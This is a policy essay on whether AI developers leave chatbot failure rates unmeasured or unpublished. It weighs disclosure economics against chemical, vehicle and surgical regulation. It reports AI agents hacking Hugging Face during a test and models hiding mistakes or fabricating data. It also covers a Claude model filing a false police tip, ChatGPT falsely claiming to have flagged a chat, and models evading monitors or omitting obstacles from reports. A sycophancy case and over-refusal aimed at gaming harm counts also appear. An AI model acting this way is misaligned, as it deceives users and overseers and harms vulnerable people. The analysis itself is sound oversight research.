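OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, came close in December 2025 to giving a hallucination rate for ordinary use. OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, about 0.8% of the model's claims were false, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because an answer contains many claims. With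 seven or eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer has about a 6% chance of containing an error. The share of answers with a major error was 8.8% for GPT-5.1, up from 7.3% for GPT-5, so OpenAI published evidence that one of its updates had made hallucination worse.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's later cards don't have a figure of this kind. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has a single test, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of test, as do two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in real use and warns against reading them as real-use rates. Hard cases help engineers compare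 two models because they contain more errors to count, but they don't measure how often Astra makes things up in real use.

Some of OpenAI's other claims give only the relative size of an improvement. In May 2026 it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the new default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, according to *Public evidence library*. That could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%.

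OpenAI published a hallucination rate in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, but the figure changed over the next day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% on the afternoon of the launch, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

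Whether noise can explain a change from 4.2% to 2% depends on the size of the test. Two runs of the same model could easily differ that much by chance on 200 questions, but almost never would on 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the card doesn't give the number of test items. OpenAI also noted in the announcement that its scores are the maximum at any level of effort, meaning how long the model reasons before it answers. But it explained in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of usage.

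OpenAI advertises accuracy when it has good news. Its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has a section on factuality, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, does not. Developers who tried the newer models complained of more hallucination, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). OpenAI may just have had other improvements to talk about, but Milgrom's theory predicts that a seller whose figure has got worse would also leave it out.

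Anthropic tests several kinds of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions wrong on a multilingual test of facts and said it was unsure on 55.2%. When a question rested on a false premise, the model rejected the premise 80% of the time. Anthropic had made that test harder, so the score isn't comparable with those in earlier cards. All these rates come from test questions rather than real use. Still, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, his review of OpenAI's July card, that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's lack.

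xAI, the developer of Grok, published an awkward number and shipped the model anyway. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that in August 2025 the company set itself a limit on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things it believes are false. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

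In 2025 Meta denied boosting the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

The missing figures look more like non-disclosure than strategic ignorance. OpenAI showed in 2025 that it could estimate how often its models hallucinate on realistic prompts, and it would need such estimates to improve the product.

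### Manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation within six months of each other. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous capabilities it must assess before releasing a model. Under the previous version, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

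Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. The measurability requirement is reasonable for a policy built on tests, but it can keep a risk unmeasured, because a company has less reason to develop a test for something it doesn't track. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has only three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

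Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The category covers models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm. The company then ran an experiment with 10,101 people and published the methods.

OpenAI and Google faced the same scientific difficulties, so difficulty alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped tracking the risk as Google started. But Google's decision doesn't show that OpenAI was avoiding bad news. The two companies could honestly disagree about how severe the risk is, and OpenAI announced its change publicly.

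Neither framework requires a company to find out how often its chatbot manipulates ordinary customers. Both deal mainly with extreme harm, and much of the concern is about misuse. OpenAI's cards include tests of whether a model deceives users about its work. In one test, the search tool is broken and the model has to admit it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Pretending to have searched is deceptive, but the test doesn't measure whether the model influences what people buy, do or believe about themselves.

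### Sycophancy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests had gone well and users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong.

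Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Its card for GPT-5, in August 2025, had a section on sycophancy and reported that, in early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, compared with the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI must have had some estimate of how common sycophancy was, but the card gave only the reduction. The contents page of the GPT-5.6 card, a year later, has no heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another name.

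Sycophancy is easier to measure than manipulation, and researchers had published tests for it by 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers (programs that label messages automatically) for studying emotional use of ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later applied some of them to the conversations of one user, Allan Brooks. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to him, the classifiers labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. OpenAI could have run the same analysis on a large sample of users, since one person was able to do it for Brooks.

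When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. When Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team, he got several automated messages before he reached a person. A company that relies on complaints to find failures will miss many of those failures if it handles reports this way.

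OpenAI probably had no sycophancy test because it was watching the measures it cared about, such as whether users liked the model, and these improved as the model became more sycophantic. Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation, because few people were thinking about suing over flattery in April 2025.

### Users in crisis

Early in 2025, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company could have searched for distress, since it was already searching for other things.

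OpenAI also had a warning from a study it conducted with MIT, published online in March 2025, which produced troubling findings about the heaviest users. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in the MIT Media Lab's copy of the investigation, reports that safety researchers suggested ChatGPT should nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees said that some colleagues doubted the study's size and rigour, and the idea made no progress for months.

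A small study with worrying results is a reason to run a larger one, even if this objection was sincere. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and could have run the larger study more easily than anyone else.

The parents in *Raine* sued in August 2025. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures count users who showed these signs, not bad answers from the model, so they are not failure rates. OpenAI also said its latest update had cut the rate of undesirable answers in conversations about self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it again did not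 give the rate itself.

In July 2026 OpenAI published something much closer to a failure rate. For the GPT-5.6 card, it randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data. It replaced the last answer in each with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, then used an automatic grader to look for violations of its policies. It predicted that 0.02% of Sol's answers, or 200,000 in a billion, would break the rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for the previous model.

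The forecast relies on rewriting only the last answer, so it can't show where a new model would lead a user over several weeks. OpenAI also concedes that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The denominator includes answers to people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. If one answer in 200 goes to someone in distress, and all the violations are among those answers, the failure rate for people in distress is 4%.

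OpenAI checked the method by comparing a simulation of the older GPT-5.5 with that model's actual behavior, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2. To make that comparison, OpenAI had to measure how often GPT-5.5 broke these rules in real use, a failure rate that could be useful to someone suing the company.

The corresponding sections of the cards for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra contain no such forecast. For Astra, OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its mental health tests for Astra use simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The two October cards add a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI has therefore added mental health tests while publishing less about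 how often ChatGPT fails in practice.

People at OpenAI also read some of the worst conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. The backlog prevents the group from reaching everyone who needs help, but OpenAI should still be able to estimate the failure rate from a random sample.

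### What company researchers write about

Strauss and colleagues found little research on high-stakes uses and risks at either companies or universities, but the two groups favoured different subjects. The table gives some of the paper counts from their survey, along with each count as a percentage of the group's generative AI papers. Credit for a paper is divided between the groups according to their share of its authors.

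| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the idea that companies study the failures their customers notice. Their neglect of persuasion and sycophancy is no worse than that of universities, although companies have far better data. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots. They also estimate that only 15–35% of the research on testing dealt substantively with models already in use.

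Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about their logs "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". But their data end in March 2025, before most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT. They also rely on a count of papers, which can't show why other papers weren't written.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed many of the questions. Developers were particularly secretive about how people use their models and what effect the models have. A low score on these questions is evidence that a developer didn't disclose this information, but the developer could still have measured it.

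### Disclosures that hurt the company

AI developers also publish things that make them look bad. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a test of hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, and that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. An internal team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI admitted in the report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

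California's complaint accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" such signs. OpenAI's report is evidence that staff saw some of them, which is worse for the company than having missed them because it faces claims that depend on what it knew. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could choose only how much to explain.

*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September, in which models hid mistakes and made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. OpenAI gave up a product launch, at least for a while, because of tests it ran itself,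 so this is not a case of a company trying to stay ignorant.

OpenAI has also reported bad results for models it did release. It wrote in the Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in adversarial tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and were less resistant at first to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

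Anthropic made a similar disclosure in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

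These disclosures are strong evidence that AI developers don't avoid all bad news. But nearly all the disclosures concern AI agents that exceed their instructions or mislead people about what the agents have done. Business customers care a lot about these failures, and outsiders may discover them anyway. Companies have volunteered much less about how often their chatbots harm vulnerable people. The incident reports also describe particular cases rather than failure rates.

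### When a result triggers an obligation

Even without the risk of lawsuits, safety policies can give developers a reason not to find out what their models can do. Many developers promise to add safeguards or pause if a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, so a bad result costs them money under their own rules. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

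OpenAI benefited from not having a robust test for long-term autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that same month. It rated the model's hacking ability as high, which under its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it had no robust way to test. Adler and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

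With a reliable test, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or break its own rule if the model crossed the threshold. That gave the company less reason to develop a test quickly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI avoided developing one, since long-range autonomy is hard to measure.

### Testing the explanations

If developers leave failure rates unmeasured because they fear blame, the gaps would probably be in different places than if the rates are just hard to measure. Fear of blame would probably also widen the gaps after lawsuits, lead developers to drop some tests on lawyers' advice, and make them more reluctant to monitor a released model than to test an unreleased one.

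| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding blame:** gaps where measuring is cheap and liability is high | In early 2025 OpenAI didn't search chats for distress | It has since measured both distress and bad answers about mental health | Weak support, mostly before the lawsuits |
| **Avoiding blame:** gaps widen after lawsuits | Forecasts for mental health in real use are missing from later cards | OpenAI published its crisis estimates and added tests after *Raine* | Fails for testing, mixed for publication |
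| **Avoiding blame:** lawyers stop tests | Former employees allege this about Meta's virtual reality research | No public document shows it for a chatbot | Unknown |
| **Avoiding blame:** less monitoring after launch than testing before | Developers rarely publish real-use rates | OpenAI had real-use figures for GPT-5.5 | Fails for OpenAI in 2026 |
| **Difficulty:** gaps where methods are poor | There are no public rates for manipulation or long-term delusions | OpenAI no longer publishes hallucination rates on realistic prompts, though it has a method | Good support for what developers measure, poor for what they publish |

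When developers haven't measured a failure rate, the difficulty of measuring it is a better explanation than fear of blame. But many of the missing figures were measured and not published. OpenAI has repeatedly measured failures in real use and then published only a relative improvement, or published a rate once and left it out of later system cards. The reason could be legal, because a relative improvement gives a plaintiff less to quote, or it could be marketing, because "65% fewer" sounds better than any rate above zero.

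The early gap in OpenAI's monitoring for distress is the best candidate for strategic ignorance, but indifference explains it at least as well. The company's investigators looked for what the law required and for the kinds of abuse they expected. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company proposed searching for distress and was refused.

Three people told reporters that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch in May 2024, according to an article in the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. This supports the Raine family's account of a rushed launch, but if OpenAI rushed every test, it was not singling out the ones whose results it feared.

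The scores are mostly about OpenAI, so they may not apply to companies that disclose less. Outsiders also see only the tests that developers choose to report. A test that a lawyer stopped at the planning stage would be missing from a system card, and so would a test that nobody had thought of. To tell the two apart, a court or regulator would need the research proposals that each company rejected, sorted by type of harm, and the reasons it gave at the time. If developers rejected studies of self-harm much more often than equally difficult studies of coding errors, the most likely reason would be fear of blame.

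## Would a legal duty to measure make companies look?

Economists have shown that a law requiring companies to publish everything they know can lead them to test less. This could happen if lawmakers imposed such a requirement on AI developers to stop them from keeping failure rates to themselves.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers that can test their products and publish the results. They concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. When the law requires sellers to publish every result, buyers can take silence as proof that the seller hasn't tested. The seller then gets the price of an average product and no longer needs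 to test to avoid suspicion.

In the earlier example of ten developers, a test was worth $8.60 per sale when they could hide bad results. If they must instead publish every result, and all of them obey, a developer that tests will get $90, $80, $70, $60 or $50 per sale, depending on how often its model hallucinates. The average is $70. Buyers assume that an untested model has the average hallucination rate of 6%, so they also pay $70 for one. The test is then worth nothing to the developer, which will skip it if it costs anything.

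Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar effect in a model where testing costs money. Under mandatory disclosure, companies still have some reason to test, because knowing the risk helps them set the right price, but this reason is usually too weak. Let *h* be the harm a buyer can expect from the product, *a* the most that anyone would pay for a harmless version, minus the cost of making it, and *b* the slope of a straight demand curve. A monopolist that knows *h* makes a profit of (*a* − *h*)²/4*b*, while the most that society could gain from the product is (*a* − *h*)²/2*b*. The profit is half of that maximum gain at every level of risk, so information about the risk is worth half as much to the company as to society. A test that costs $1.5 million and is worth $2 million to society is worth only $1 million to the company,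 so the company won't run it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society than mandatory disclosure because more companies test their products. Buyers then learn about more of the safe products, although they never hear about the dangerous ones. The result also holds under negligence. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because companies compensate buyers for any harm, so buyers ignore the risk. Few people harmed by a chatbot can count on full compensation, so the negligence result is probably the better guide to AI. However, Polinsky and Shavell assume that companies choose how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is, so they can't use a test result to fix it. AI developers can retrain a model, so a law that discourages testing may also prevent repairs.

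Stricter enforcement of a disclosure law can make companies hide less but also test less. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that inspects companies and fines those that hide bad results. The fines make companies less willing to test in the hope of good news. When inspectors find nothing hidden, a silent company also looks more trustworthy, so it has less reason to test. The best fine may therefore be smaller than the largest one available. Still, enforcement improved welfare in many of the paper's examples.

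Their main real-world case is medicine. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the danger. A 2007 US law then required companies to post the results of clinical trials. A duty to publish can discourage only optional tests. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a new drug, but most tests of AI models are optional.

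Requiring companies to reveal whether they test could also backfire. In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a seller would like to promise not to gather evidence. If evidence is inexpensive and nobody can see whether the seller gathers it, the promise isn't credible, because the seller is tempted to test in secret and publish good news. Making testing visible lets the seller keep the promise, and buyers may then learn nothing.

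### Adding a penalty for not testing

Mandatory measurement makes ignorance itself expensive. In the worked example from the section on the case for not measuring, the developer expected to pay $13 million if it tested for a flaw and $6 million if it didn't. Let *P* be the penalty it expects for not testing. It will test if

*T* + *q* × (the smaller of *F* and *K*) < *q* × *U* + *P*

where *T* is the cost of the test, *q* the chance of a flaw, *F* the cost of a fix, and *K* and *U* the liability of a company that knew and of one that didn't. In the example, *P* must be more than $7 million. If the regulator catches only one in five developers that don't test, the fine has to be more than $35 million.

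A developer that tests may still ignore the result. If *K* were $20 million instead of $100 million, a penalty of just over $1 million would make it test, but it would still ship the flawed model. The regulator would at least have the failure rate and could demand a repair.

A more serious problem arises if the developer can choose its own test. Suppose it picks one that costs $200,000 and detects the flaw only one time in ten. Its expected cost in millions is 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20), or $6.8 million, which is $6.2 million less than with the good test. Raising *P* has no effect because the developer has obeyed the law. Society expects to lose about $23 million, compared with $24 million if nobody tests and $13 million with the good test.

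### American chemicals law before and after 2016

For four decades, US law on industrial chemicals came close to requiring disclosure without measurement. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice with any test data it had, but it didn't have to produce any. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) cites a finding that only about 17% of these notices contained information on long-term safety. A company that reported a danger could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales, while one that hadn't looked could truthfully report that it knew of no danger.

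EPA could order tests of a chemical already on the market only after showing either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and substantial amounts could reach people or the environment. A U.S. Senate report (2015) noted the concern that this is often difficult to show without the information the tests would provide. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, states that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. GAO reported in 2013 that a rule requiring tests could take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out.

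Wagner reproduces estimates from a 1984 study in which the National Research Council looked for toxicity data on a sample of chemicals of each type.

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
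| Industrial chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Industrial chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Drugs and pesticides generally needed tests and approval before sale, and they had the most data. The law may not explain the whole difference, because drugs are meant to affect the body and companies would study them anyway. Companies tested their best-selling industrial chemicals no more often than others, which is hard to explain if they skipped tests only because the tests weren't worth the money. Wagner, like Ramakrishnan, puts part of the blame on the rule that victims must prove causation.

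Companies produced some data without being ordered to. In 1998, EPA set up a programme with industry and environmental groups through which companies began to provide basic test data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts. The industry did not agree to test another 300 that the programme had originally identified. The programme suggests that public pressure can make companies produce data, but EPA still had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

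Congress reformed the law in 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It issued its first such order in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Three Lawsuits Aim to Shape EPA’s Use of Chemical Test Orders* (2022).

EPA still has to justify each order. In March 2022 it told seven companies to test whether long-term exposure to the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms the reproduction of earthworms and birds. The companies' trade group challenged the bird test, which involved feeding the chemical to quail, and in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* (2024) a federal appeals court set the order aside. EPA had explained that it had no long-term data on birds, but the court held that EPA had not shown with enough public evidence how the existing information supported the need for a new test. The court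 also refused to consider files that EPA had not made public when it issued the order. EPA could try again, but more than two years had passed, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

### Europe's rule of "no data, no market"

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before they can sell it. In the cost model, *P* is the loss of the whole European market, which for most products far exceeds the cost of testing.

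By the rule's last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency. But roughly seven in ten of the dossiers that the agency had checked in detail by then lacked important safety information. The share among all dossiers may have been lower, because the agency often picked ones it suspected of having gaps. Some companies had argued that data on a similar chemical made a new test unnecessary, which can be a good way to avoid animal testing but can also be an excuse not to test.

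REACH made companies submit data on thousands of chemicals, something the American law had failed to do. But a company could enter the market once its dossier passed a basic completeness check, and the agency initially had to examine only 5% of dossiers more closely. The EU raised this to 20% in 2020. A company that expects nobody to read its dossier has a reason to submit a weak one, like the developer with the $200,000 test.

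### Counting crashes

A regulator can also require companies to count failures after a product is on sale. Since June 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order also covers crashes involving cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was in use shortly before the crash.

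In its first release of data, in June 2022, NHTSA counted 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them Teslas. It warned against using the figures to rank companies. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drove with the systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Teslas send crash data to Tesla automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A carmaker that installs better monitoring therefore has more crashes to report. Zuckerberg made the same complaint about reports of child abuse images. Having more to report gives companies a reason not to install the monitoring.

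NHTSA could still use the reports to investigate crashes it might not have heard about otherwise. Outsiders can sometimes check the reports, because a crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and police records. In 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to pay $1.5 million after submitting reports that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions may leave no evidence outside the developer's own logs. To copy the crash order for chatbots, a regulator would need to require a minimum level of monitoring, ask for the total number of conversations, and have access to a sample of them.

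### When the number improves and patients get worse

In 1990 New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and it later did the same for individual surgeons. The adjusted death rate in the state fell by about 41% between 1989 and 1992, an apparent success.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients, whether or not they had surgery, in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced similar report cards, with those in other states. The patients chosen for bypass surgery in the two states became healthier on average relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were avoiding difficult cases. Report cards also seemed to help very ill patients find better hospitals. But overall, care became more expensive and results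 got worse, particularly for the sickest patients. The study covered only the first few years, so it can't rule out later benefits.

Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 2.8 patients die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 risky patients and 15% of them die without the operation, an average of 3.8 patients die, yet the surgeon's published death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. Adjusting for risk should remove this advantage, but it can only account for recorded risks.

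A chatbot that ended every conversation in which someone mentioned suicide would likewise give almost no harmful answers. Many people would lose a source of help, and some would move to a worse chatbot. A regulator could reduce this problem by also counting refusals and judging how well the developer serves everyone in distress, not only those its chatbot responds to. The New York figures would have been harder to improve by selecting patients if they had covered everyone with serious heart disease.

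### Who designs the test and who runs it

Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could also perfectly control what companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and didn't require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers had to expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes but didn't have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

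Companies know their products better than outsiders do, but have reason to choose uninformative tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz show in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019) that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide. A planner could make the tests more informative, and reduce wasteful spending on them, by raising the standard for passing. A certificate that a chatbot "meets safety requirements" would report the result of a pass/fail test, but a failure rate with an error margin would tell users more.

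As a compromise, the regulator could set the question and the required precision. It might ask how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people in crisis, require a random sample of real conversations, and set a maximum margin of error. The developer could then propose a method, which the regulator could reject. This would rule out the $200,000 test, but only if someone at the regulator could recognise it.

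There is also a case for outside testing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers can't ensure safety by evaluating their own models, because they profit from release and their testers are mostly adult technical professionals who look for failures they can imagine. It also objects to testing only before release, since dependence on a chatbot may develop over months. Outside testers would have the same problem if they tested only before release, so they would need access to conversations after release.

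*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise calls third-party assessment essential, and values assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. These assessors would still need the developer's permission to test its models, which is the access problem Ramakrishnan raised.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In a study reported in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. Air pollution is easier to recheck than manipulation by a chatbot, but a regulator could have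 two teams independently grade the same sample of conversations.

### Objections to a duty to measure

Testing is expensive, and a fixed cost burdens a small company more. A $2 million programme is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. The chemical industry has made a similar complaint about the EPA. *Vinyl Institute Inc. v EPA Amicus Brief*, which supported the companies in the quail case, objected that the agency planned to issue 75 test orders a year and was causing unwarranted costs and delays.

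The usual answer is to increase the duty with the size of the company. REACH requires more data as a company's tonnage rises, and companies that register the same substance have to share data from animal tests. A law on chatbots could similarly require more data as the number of conversations rises. But a companion app with few users could still be very dangerous to them, and a complete exemption for small companies would leave such apps out. Small companies might instead have to provide a rough estimate, such as the one from 10,000 conversations described earlier.

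Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation and outside checks didn't stifle innovation in aviation, and even encouraged it by making liability more predictable. Aviation may not be a good guide to the effect on start-ups, because a few very large manufacturers make most airliners. But aviation does suggest that an industry can keep developing complicated products when the law requires extensive testing.

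Another objection is that a law would lock in today's tests. Developers would optimise for them, and the results would reflect real use less and less. Sampling recent conversations would help, because the sample changes as users and models change. The regulator would still need to revise the definition of a failure, and to be able to do so quickly. The quail case shows the risk of giving an agency the power to order tests while requiring it to defend the need for each one in court.

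Some developers might also have good reasons not to publish a result. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its AI. A public warning helps others prepare, but it may reveal how advanced the laboratory is and lead a rival to speed up its research. In the model, paying laboratories to report more produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce this effect. The argument is strongest for capabilities such as hacking. It hardly applies to how often a chatbot flatters its users, and developers could misuse it to keep embarrassing figures secret. A law could require developers to send every result to the regulator and let them ask for secrecy only where publication would reveal a dangerous capability.

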